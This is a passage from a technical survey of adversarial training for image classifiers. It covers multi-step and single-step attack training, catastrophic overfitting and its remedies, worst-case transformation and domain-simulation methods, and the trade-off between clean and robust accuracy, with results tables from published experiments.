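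A deep network's loss doesn't change linearly with its input, so following the gradient calculated at the starting point may lead to a harmless change. A search in several steps recalculates the gradient at each step and can change direction. It may still stop at a local peak, but when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses were tightly clustered. For this reason, and because each image gets a new starting point the next time it is used in training, they use only one at a time. The clustering doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak that none of the searches reached.

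### Why the gradient at the worst point serves for the weights

The weight update treats the alteration as fixed, although the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives the conditions under which this is valid. A small change in the weights moves the worst alteration slightly, but to a first approximation this movement doesn't affect the loss, and only the direct effect of the weights matters. This is because the loss is flat around a maximum inside the allowed set, and at the edge the limit stops the alteration from moving further in the direction that would raise the loss.

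The linear example confirms this. With the alteration fixed, the margin is w · (0.4, 0.3), so its gradient with respect to the weights is (0.4, 0.3). Differentiating the general rule, which allows for the adversary's response, gives the same gradient, x − ε sign(w) = (0.4, 0.3). A training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89). An ordinary step on the unaltered input would give (2.16, −0.94). The adversarial step moves the second weight nearly twice as far towards zero, so the adversary can reduce the margin less by altering the second input.

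The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights and a search that finds the true maximum. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. They also point out that if the search finds only a local maximum, it is still the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update at least reduces the loss on that altered image. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that training on a perturbation that isn't the worst case can give a useless update direction, or a gradient of zero that stops training.

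Even with a perfect search, an update can increase the worst-case loss when two alterations tie for worst. Suppose that lowering a weight by t reduces the loss on one alteration by t and raises it on the other by 2t. If the search returns the alteration whose loss falls, training lowers the weight and the worst-case loss rises by 2t, however small the step. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample of this sort to a corollary in Mądry and colleagues' paper. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a tie it can rise in both directions.

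Latorre and colleagues' corrected update made faster progress early in training on CIFAR-10. The usual update still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, both standard components, and they say current theory can't explain why. The case for the usual update is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, it steadily reduced the loss on adversarial training images.

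### Radius, steps and cost

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 brightness levels and a search of seven steps of 2 levels each. On MNIST, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, they used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so a search that starts near the original image can reach the edge of the allowed set and still change direction.

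An attack with more steps finds inputs with higher loss, though the loss levels off after a few steps. Lengthening the attack on the trained CIFAR-10 model from seven steps to 20 still cut its accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

A radius of more than half the brightness range is too large to be useful, because the adversary can then turn any image uniform grey. If the network is small, training can fail at much smaller radii. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks trained against the multi-step search ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. If clean training error jumps when the radius is increased, the solution may be a larger network as well as a smaller radius.

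Each search step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another of each. Training with a seven-step search therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with a single-step search takes about twice as much. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed more than 20 methods on the same network with the same training schedule. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of these methods, averaged over three runs. LIET is a single-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

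| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from the original image | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| Single step from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

LIET's accuracy under attack is within half a percentage point of multi-step training's, and it takes 37% as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET was slightly more accurate (19.88% against 19.77%) and took 11,463 seconds rather than 28,573. The benchmark does not test shifted data, so it can't show whether LIET would match multi-step training there.

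The 37.28% figure for plain single-step training makes the method look better than it is, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images. That version presumably dates from before the model's robustness collapsed.

### How single-step training collapses

*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. (Robust overfitting, which a later section covers, is a gradual decline on test images.) The training log doesn't show this drop because it records the error under the single-step attack, which stays low.

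Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in plain single-step training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, the steepest part of the fall took 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so someone choosing between checkpoints by clean test error would pick the collapsed model.

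Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained such a model with a fixed change of 8 brightness levels, then tested the single-step attack at other sizes. A change of 2 levels did serious damage, while a change of 6 did little. The model had lowered its loss around the point where the training attack landed, but left a region of high loss between that point and the original image. The single-step attack jumps over that region, but a multi-step search finds it. Once this happens, the altered images are no harder for the model than clean ones, so the extra computation of adversarial training produces something close to ordinary training.

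Pan's measurements suggest that the model does not recover because returning to robust weights would change the training loss very little. He moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value.

Early remedies mostly delayed the problem. Starting from a random point helps, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to smaller perturbations on average, which make a linear approximation of the loss more accurate. The same work found that random starts fail at larger radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. A smaller step of 4/255 avoided the collapse in *Revisiting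 and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), but smaller steps also explore less of the perturbation set.

Another approach is to let robustness collapse and then restore it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to multi-step training for a few batches whenever robustness vanished. The model collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

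### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Pan's own remedy is also a repair. Training keeps a running average of the weights, which changes slowly as the weights drift. After each epoch, a ten-step attack on held-out images measures robust accuracy, and if this has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the weights are reset to the average. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. On one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.94%.

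Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching multi-step training in about half the time (1.05 hours against roughly 2). However, Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work with plain single-step training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

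Teymourian and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by changing the step size. They compare the gradient at the start of the single step with the gradient at its end, which training already computes for the weight update. When the two stop pointing in the same direction, the loss has begun to curve. In one run, the agreement between the gradients started to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated.

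Their method, SORA, turns a related measurement into a step size:

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

Here v is a running average of the fraction of the slope that remains at the end of the step. If the loss climbs in a straight line, v is 1 and the rule uses the maximum step. If the climb has levelled off, v is 0. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the step is about 5 when v = 0 and about 10 when v = 0.5, with a maximum of 16 when ε is 8. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, so the model can't adapt to one fixed distance.

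On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, removing the adjustment cut accuracy against a ten-step attack from 45.56% to 17.23%. Two earlier single-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, scored 1.9% on PathMNIST under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA, although both had reached more than 47% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

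A single-step method that is stable on a public benchmark may therefore still collapse on a user's own images. Running a multi-step attack on a small held-out set after every epoch detects most such failures with little computation. But in one of Pan's runs without the reset, robust accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while the model lost its robustness on the test set.

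## Training on worst-case transformations and simulated domains

Robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over to larger ones. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, choosing the worst combination for each digit. An ordinary network classified 26.0% of these digits correctly, compared with 1.2% for a network trained against small pixel changes. Someone who expects tilted cameras or an unfamiliar city therefore has to train on larger changes, and finding the worst of these requires a different kind of search.

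### Drawing several transformations and keeping the worst

Gradient ascent does badly at finding the worst combination of rotation and shift for an image, although it has only three numbers to search (an angle and two shift distances) rather than thousands of pixel values. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the search gets stuck on low peaks and flat stretches. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% clean accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 steps of gradient ascent reduced accuracy only to 62.7%. Trying all 775 settings on a grid reduced it to 2.8%, and taking the worst of ten random settings reduced it to 20.1%.

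A grid search is too slow to repeat throughout training, so worst-of-k training samples k random transformations of each image instead. It calculates the loss on each and updates the weights using the one with the highest loss. The experiments used k = 10, which requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, and takes about six times as long.

Random augmentation minimises the average loss over transformations a, whereas worst-of-k minimises the average of a maximum:

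$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L(\theta,a(x),y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_k}\Big[\max_{i\le k}L(\theta,a_i(x),y)\Big]$$

The two are the same when k is 1, and the second approaches the true worst case as k grows. With ten draws, the chosen transformation is rarely the worst one permitted, but on average its loss is higher than that of about 91% of the permitted transformations.

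The difference between random augmentation and worst-of-ten training matters most when only a few transformations cause errors. If a model fails at 10% of angles, random augmentation trains on one of those angles 10% of the time. Worst-of-ten training does so whenever at least one of its ten draws is such an angle, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the two methods with the same range of transformations.

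| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

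The middle column is the most relevant to distribution shift, because the angle of a badly mounted camera is not the worst one for every scene. Worst-of-ten also did better than random augmentation there, by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain may be overstated, since random augmentation lowered that model's clean accuracy by 10 points, which suggests a poorly tuned baseline. Both methods also trained on the same transformations that the test used, so the experiment provides little evidence about other shifts.

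### Simulating a harder domain

Worst-of-k needs a list of transformations. Volpi and colleagues do without one by letting gradient ascent change the pixels freely, subject to their feature-space penalty. In their experiment on digits, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with 10,000 labelled digits and train the network in the ordinary way for 100 steps, each on a batch of 32 images.
2. Freeze the weights and draw 10,000 images at random from the dataset.
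3. Copy each image x₀ and alter the copy x by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty.
4. Add the altered copies to the dataset with their original labels.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been K rounds.
6. Train on the enlarged dataset, without any further search.

Each step of the search in line 3 is

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\Big\{L(\theta,x,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2\Big\}$$

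where g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, γ the weight of the penalty and η the step size. At the start the copy and the original coincide, so the penalty has no slope and the first step simply follows the loss. After that, the penalty pulls the copy back. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a loss of 2x and a penalty of 2(x − x₀)², a step size of 0.1 moves the point by 0.2, then 0.12, then 0.072, and it settles 0.5 away from where it started.

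Line 2 draws from the enlarged dataset, so later rounds can alter an image already altered in an earlier round. The penalty then measures only the distance from that image, not from the original digit. More rounds therefore let the simulated data move further from the source than a single round would.

Unlike adversarial training, this method keeps the original images in the dataset and runs the search only K times instead of at every update. With the settings above, the first search comes after the network has trained on 3,200 images, less than a third of one pass through the data, and the fourth comes after 12,800. Most of the training happens after that, on a fixed set of images that were hard for a barely trained network. This saves computation, but many of those images may no longer be hard by the end of training.

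The search also alters each image separately, whereas a real new domain tends to change all its images in a similar way.

### Results on digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues tested the trained networks on four other digit datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST-M places MNIST digits over coloured backgrounds, SYN is computer-generated, and USPS contains handwritten digits from US mail. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) and *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the experiment as a baseline for their own methods. The first two rows below use γ = 1 and four rounds. Volpi and colleagues describe these figures as averages over ten runs in their text but over twenty in a caption.

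| Experiment | Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | ordinary | 28.3% | 54.8% | 40.6% | 78.9% |
| | with simulated data | 33.5% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 76.8% |
| Qiao and colleagues | ordinary | 27.8% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 76.9% |
| | with simulated data | 35.5% | 60.4% | 45.3% | 77.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ordinary | 32.0% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 79.9% |
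| | with simulated data | 35.7% | 58.7% | 47.2% | 80.4% |

In all three experiments, performance on the three distant collections improved by roughly 3 to 8 points. The networks still classified these collections poorly, getting about two of every three house numbers wrong.

Volpi and colleagues found that their method reduced accuracy on USPS. They explain that USPS is so similar to MNIST that the worst-case search never explores the region where the USPS digits lie. The method trades some accuracy near the source for accuracy further away. This fits the bound by Li and colleagues, in which too large a radius only adds to the loss.

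The evidence for the loss itself is weaker than the evidence for its explanation. Volpi and colleagues tried 44 combinations of penalty and number of rounds, and accuracy on USPS was below the ordinary network's in every one. But all 44 comparisons use the same baseline figure, so a baseline that was high by chance could produce the whole pattern, and neither of the later papers found a loss. It is safer to conclude that the method does not help on data resembling the source. For such data, a user who has unlabelled target images can do better by training on them. ADDA, which does this, clearly outperformed Volpi and colleagues' method on USPS.

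The choice of penalty, γ, mattered surprisingly little. With four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as γ went from one millionth to 10,000. If the penalty determined the size of the neighbourhood, a ten-billion-fold change should have had a larger effect. The fixed number of search steps may instead limit how far the images move. The number of rounds had a clearer effect. At γ = 1, accuracy rose from 28.4% after one round to 33.5% after four.

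The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. The network had to label every pixel as road, car, building or another class. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested in two other places at dawn, in fog, at night, in spring and in winter. For each class, they divided the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaged the results over all classes. A perfect score is 100.

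The improvement was largest when the training images showed a highway at night, with the average over the ten test conditions rising from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained only on night scenes becomes strongly biased towards darkness. However, when the training images showed a city in spring, the average fell from 20.2 to 17.9, and results got worse in nine of the ten conditions.

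Qiao and colleagues repeated three of the highway experiments with the same type of network but far more accurate baselines.

| Training images | Original experiment: ordinary | With simulated data | Repeat: ordinary | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

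The original gains of 5 to 7 points shrank to between 1 and 2 in the repeat. In the fog and spring domains, the network trained normally in the repeat scored well above the network trained on worst-case inputs in the original. Much of the original improvement may therefore have been due to an undertrained baseline.

### Moving the simulated data further away

Several successors start from the complaint that the feature penalty keeps the altered images too close to the source. Qiao and colleagues counter it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They train the autoencoder on the source images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. The search in their method, M-ADA, then maximises

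$$L(\theta,x,y)-\alpha\,(\text{distance in features})+\beta\,(\text{reconstruction error})$$

The last term rewards images that look unlike the source, while the middle term keeps their features close to those of the source images. M-ADA also changes the training procedure. It takes a trial training step on the source images, measures the adjusted network's loss on each simulated domain, and updates the original weights using both the source and simulated-domain losses. This favours updates that reduce the source loss without raising the loss on the simulated domains.

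Average accuracy over the four digit collections rose from 54.6% with Volpi and colleagues' method to 59.5% with Qiao and colleagues' method. Removing the autoencoder term lowered it to 55.4%, so that term accounts for most of the gain. Removing the two-stage update lowered it only to 58.6%, and removing the feature penalty only to 58.7%. The last result agrees with the earlier indication that the penalty, on which the theoretical guarantee depends, adds little accuracy in practice. Accuracy was highest with three simulated domains and fell as Qiao and colleagues added more.

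Qiao and colleagues found that M-ADA also predicts faster and more accurately than the group of models that Volpi and colleagues train with different penalties. M-ADA took 3.1 milliseconds per prediction and was 59.5% accurate, while the group took 22.1 milliseconds and was 55.8% accurate.

Zhao and colleagues add a different term, β times the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Adding this term can change which altered image the search picks. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 1% on one altered image and 50% on another. The losses are 4.61 and 0.69, so the original search picks the first image. The entropies are 0.06 and 0.69. With β = 10, the value they use for digits, the totals are 5.17 and 7.62, so the search picks the second.

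The new search therefore looks for images on which the model's predictions are uncertain instead of confidently wrong, which takes one extra line of code. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it raised average accuracy on the four digit collections from 55.5% to 58.7%, although accuracy on USPS fell from 80.4% to 79.1%. They also tested it on PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their networks, trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, averaged 72.2% accuracy, against 69.9% for Volpi and colleagues' method. A possible danger is that predictions can be uncertain because the image no longer shows anything recognisable.

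Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity With Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, use a second neural network to search for worst-case transformations of whole images. They start this network afresh for each batch and train it for a fixed number of steps to increase the classifier's error. A network can change colours and textures across an image together, which separate changes to each pixel rarely do, and restarting it keeps it from repeating the same kind of change. Gokhale and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard tests with a single source domain. They also argue against relying on a fixed list of random augmentations, because the list may not include changes that are large enough or of the right kind.

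### Adding a consistency penalty

Gokhale and colleagues also penalise the classifier when its predictions for the original and the transformed image differ. To see how much such a penalty contributes, a trainer has to add it with and without a worst-case search. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, did this. Their penalty is the squared distance between the class scores for an image and those for its altered version:

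$$L(\theta,x,y)+L(\theta,a(x),y)+\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(a(x))\|^2$$

Here f gives the scores before their conversion to probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (This is the form for fixed augmentation; details differ between their methods.)

One experiment trained CIFAR-10 networks on images rotated clockwise by up to 60 degrees. Two methods always used the upright image and the 60-degree rotation, and two used whichever of five angles from 0 to 60 degrees gave the highest loss. The table averages each method's results over those five angles and over four angles outside the training range, from 300 to 345 degrees, which are equivalent to counterclockwise rotations of 15 to 60 degrees.

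| Training | 0° to 60° | 300° to 345° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| Fixed rotation | 72.2% | 39.4% |
| Fixed rotation with penalty | 80.3% | 49.4% |
| Worst rotation | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| Worst rotation with penalty | 88.3% | 49.7% |

Choosing the worst rotation helped a good deal inside the training range, partly because those networks were trained on angles that the fixed-rotation networks never were. It made almost no difference outside the range, where the penalty added 10.0 points with the fixed rotation and 11.5 with the worst one. This suggests that the penalty may be the more valuable part of the method for a user who can't predict the shift.

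The penalty also reversed the loss of clean accuracy. On upright CIFAR-10 images, training on worst-case rotations alone reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 74.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.1%. On MNIST, training on worst-case contrast changes reduced clean accuracy from 99.2% to 84.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 99.4%. Without the penalty, the worst-case method trains only on the altered images, whereas training with the penalty also uses the originals in every update.

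The combination was the best of the four on larger tests too, though not always by much. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, accuracy was 12.0% with ordinary training, 13.6% with fixed augmentation and 14.9% with the combination. Wang, Huang and colleagues did not include random draws in any of these comparisons, so they did not test whether a worst-case search beats ordinary random augmentation with the same penalty.

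### Does worst-case choice beat random choice?

The strongest random method in these comparisons is AugMix. It copies an image three times, applies one to three random operations to each copy, and blends the copies with each other and with the original in random proportions. It also has a consistency penalty. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the altered copies, the result is

$$x^*=(1-m)\,x+m\,(w_1c_1+w_2c_2+w_3c_3)$$

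with weights w that add up to 1. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keep the random operations but use gradient ascent to choose m and the weights. The adversary therefore controls only four numbers. Many of the operations, such as reducing the number of brightness levels, give gradient ascent no slope to follow, but blending always does.

In another experiment, the adversary had more control. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested on clean and corrupted images.

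| What the adversary chooses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adversary | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| Blending proportions (AugMax) | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| Strength of each operation | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| Both | 56.61% | 38.65% |

When an adversary chose both the operations' strengths and the proportions, the resulting network did worse than an ordinarily trained one on both clean and corrupted images. Wang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because a full worst-case search keeps producing similar images. Another possible reason is that the harshest settings remove the object from the picture, as Luo and colleagues found with strong cropping.

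This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that training on the worst of ten rotations worked better than training on random ones. But they tested on the transformations they had trained on, whereas AugMix and AugMax leave out operations that overlap with the test corruptions. Together with the rotation results above, this suggests that choosing the worst case helps when the training transformations include the test shift, and that variety matters more when the shift is unknown.

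Only part of AugMax's small advantage over AugMix comes from worst-case blending. The AugMax network in the table also uses new normalisation layers, which keep separate statistics for clean and altered images and standardise part of each image's features individually. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a wider network, with three runs of each. Adding the new layers to AugMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 89.01% to 89.74%, and adding worst-case blending as well raised it to 90.67%. The blending therefore accounted for about 0.9 points of the 1.7-point gain on CIFAR-10-C, and for 1.3 points of the 1.8-point gain on CIFAR-100-C.

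AugMax's gain was close to zero on ImageNet, where accuracy on corrupted images rose from 34.58% to 35.01%. Clean accuracy fell from 68.06% to 67.62%, and each pass through the data took 45% longer. AugMax helped more on the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1, where it reached 90.64% accuracy, compared with 88.90% for both AugMix and ordinary training. That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the worst-case search and how much from the new layers.

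The methods that simulate whole domains do less well when compared with random augmentation. Zhao and colleagues compared their entropy version of Volpi and colleagues' method with Mixup, which blends random pairs of images and their labels. Averaged over four types of network, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.5% with Mixup, 75.1% with Volpi and colleagues' method and 80.5% with the entropy version. On CIFAR-100-C, Volpi and colleagues' method reached 48.6% and Mixup 47.4%.

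Zhao and colleagues did not test AugMix, but the AugMax experiments include two of the same network types, and the ordinary networks in the two papers score within about a point of each other. On those two types, the entropy method, which searches for hard images by gradient ascent, reached 83.3% and 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix, which uses random augmentation with a consistency penalty, reached 89.0% and 89.1%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100-C, where the entropy method reached 52.8% and 57.3% and AugMix reached 64.6% and 65.4%. The training schedules were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 6 to 12 points.

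Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, reached a similar view from tests on new domains. They applied two random operations, chosen from a list of 17, to each image and penalised any change in the prediction. They report that this alone matched the best published results. Adding a network that learns to rotate, stretch and shift images in harmful ways improved accuracy further, so the worst-case search again supplemented random augmentation.

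All these experiments used convolutional networks from before 2025. In the 2026 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the best robust method's gain on CIFAR-10-C was about as small as the gain from adding worst-case blending to AugMix, though the adversary and the baseline were different. Because these gains are so small, a user can credit the adversary's search with an improvement only after training the same network with random choices instead, keeping the consistency penalty and the layers unchanged.

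## Limiting the loss of clean accuracy

Training on altered images usually raises the error on unaltered ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet that reached 92.20% clean accuracy after ordinary training. They trained some networks only on altered images and others on batches that were half altered and half clean.

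| Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy, altered only | Clean accuracy, half and half | Robust accuracy, altered only | Robust accuracy, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the radius. At 8/255, mixing in clean images recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Someone who expects fog but no attacker might prefer this trade-off, although the experiment did not test either network in fog. The loss does not always occur, since on MNIST a network trained with changes of up to 0.1 was as accurate on clean digits as an ordinary one (99.36% against 99.31%).

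Researchers disagree about why training on worst-case inputs lowers clean accuracy, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the drop comes from too few examples or a poor training method, more data or a better method could remove it, but if it is inherent in the data, a user can only decide how much of it to accept.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset on which no method can avoid losing clean accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

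When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.997% of the time.

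An adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.08, cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it can subtract 0.08y from each weak feature, which moves the feature's mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, its mean for the opposite label. The averaging classifier is then right 0.003% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an adversary with a radius of at least 2η

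$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs two numbers. Let A be the rate at which the classifier contradicts its features when all of them point to the same label. Let B be the rate at which it follows the first feature when the weak ones disagree with it. On clean data the weak features point to the true label. The first feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier then errs at rate A. Otherwise the first feature is wrong, and the classifier errs whenever it follows it:

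$$\text{clean error}=pA+(1-p)B$$

Under attack the weak features point to the wrong label. If the first feature is right, the classifier succeeds only by following it. If the first feature is wrong too, the classifier succeeds only by contradicting everything it sees:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=pB+(1-p)A$$

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the robust accuracy because p is at least one half. The clean error is at most δ, so the robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p).

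With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to at most 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the theorem is about the data distribution and does not depend on sample size.

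A user who faces no attacker needs to know how much a real shift would weaken the weak features. In the example, if the shift shrinks their mean and leaves the first feature unchanged, the averaging classifier remains more accurate until the mean falls to about 41% of its training value. Ordinary training is therefore better for milder shifts, and worst-case training for more severe ones.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

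### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image datasets allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 8/255. In SVHN it was 0.094, or three times the radius, after they removed three faulty examples.

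When classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class provably gives a perfect classifier. An input that moves by at most r stays within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so it cannot end up closer to a wrong class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation radius.

Building this classifier requires knowing the full extent of each class, including images that nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and that the underlying distributions may be closer together. A more serious problem is that a sample from the artificial dataset above would pass the same separation test. Among 50,000 such examples, every pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 50 times the adversary's radius of 0.08. Yet the theorem rules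 out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on that distribution. Separation between sampled images therefore does not show that the trade-off is avoidable.

Human vision is a better argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people recognise the altered images as easily as the originals. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use brittle cues that people ignore.

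Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 100.00% clean accuracy on the training images and 93.81% on the test images, while adversarial training gave 99.84% and 83.51%. Adversarial training therefore raised clean training error by only 0.16 points but widened the gap between clean training and test accuracy from 6.19 to 16.33 points. This suggests that the network fails to learn rules that carry over to new images, though a large network can also memorise training images that its robust features do not explain.

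If poor generalisation causes the loss of clean accuracy, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

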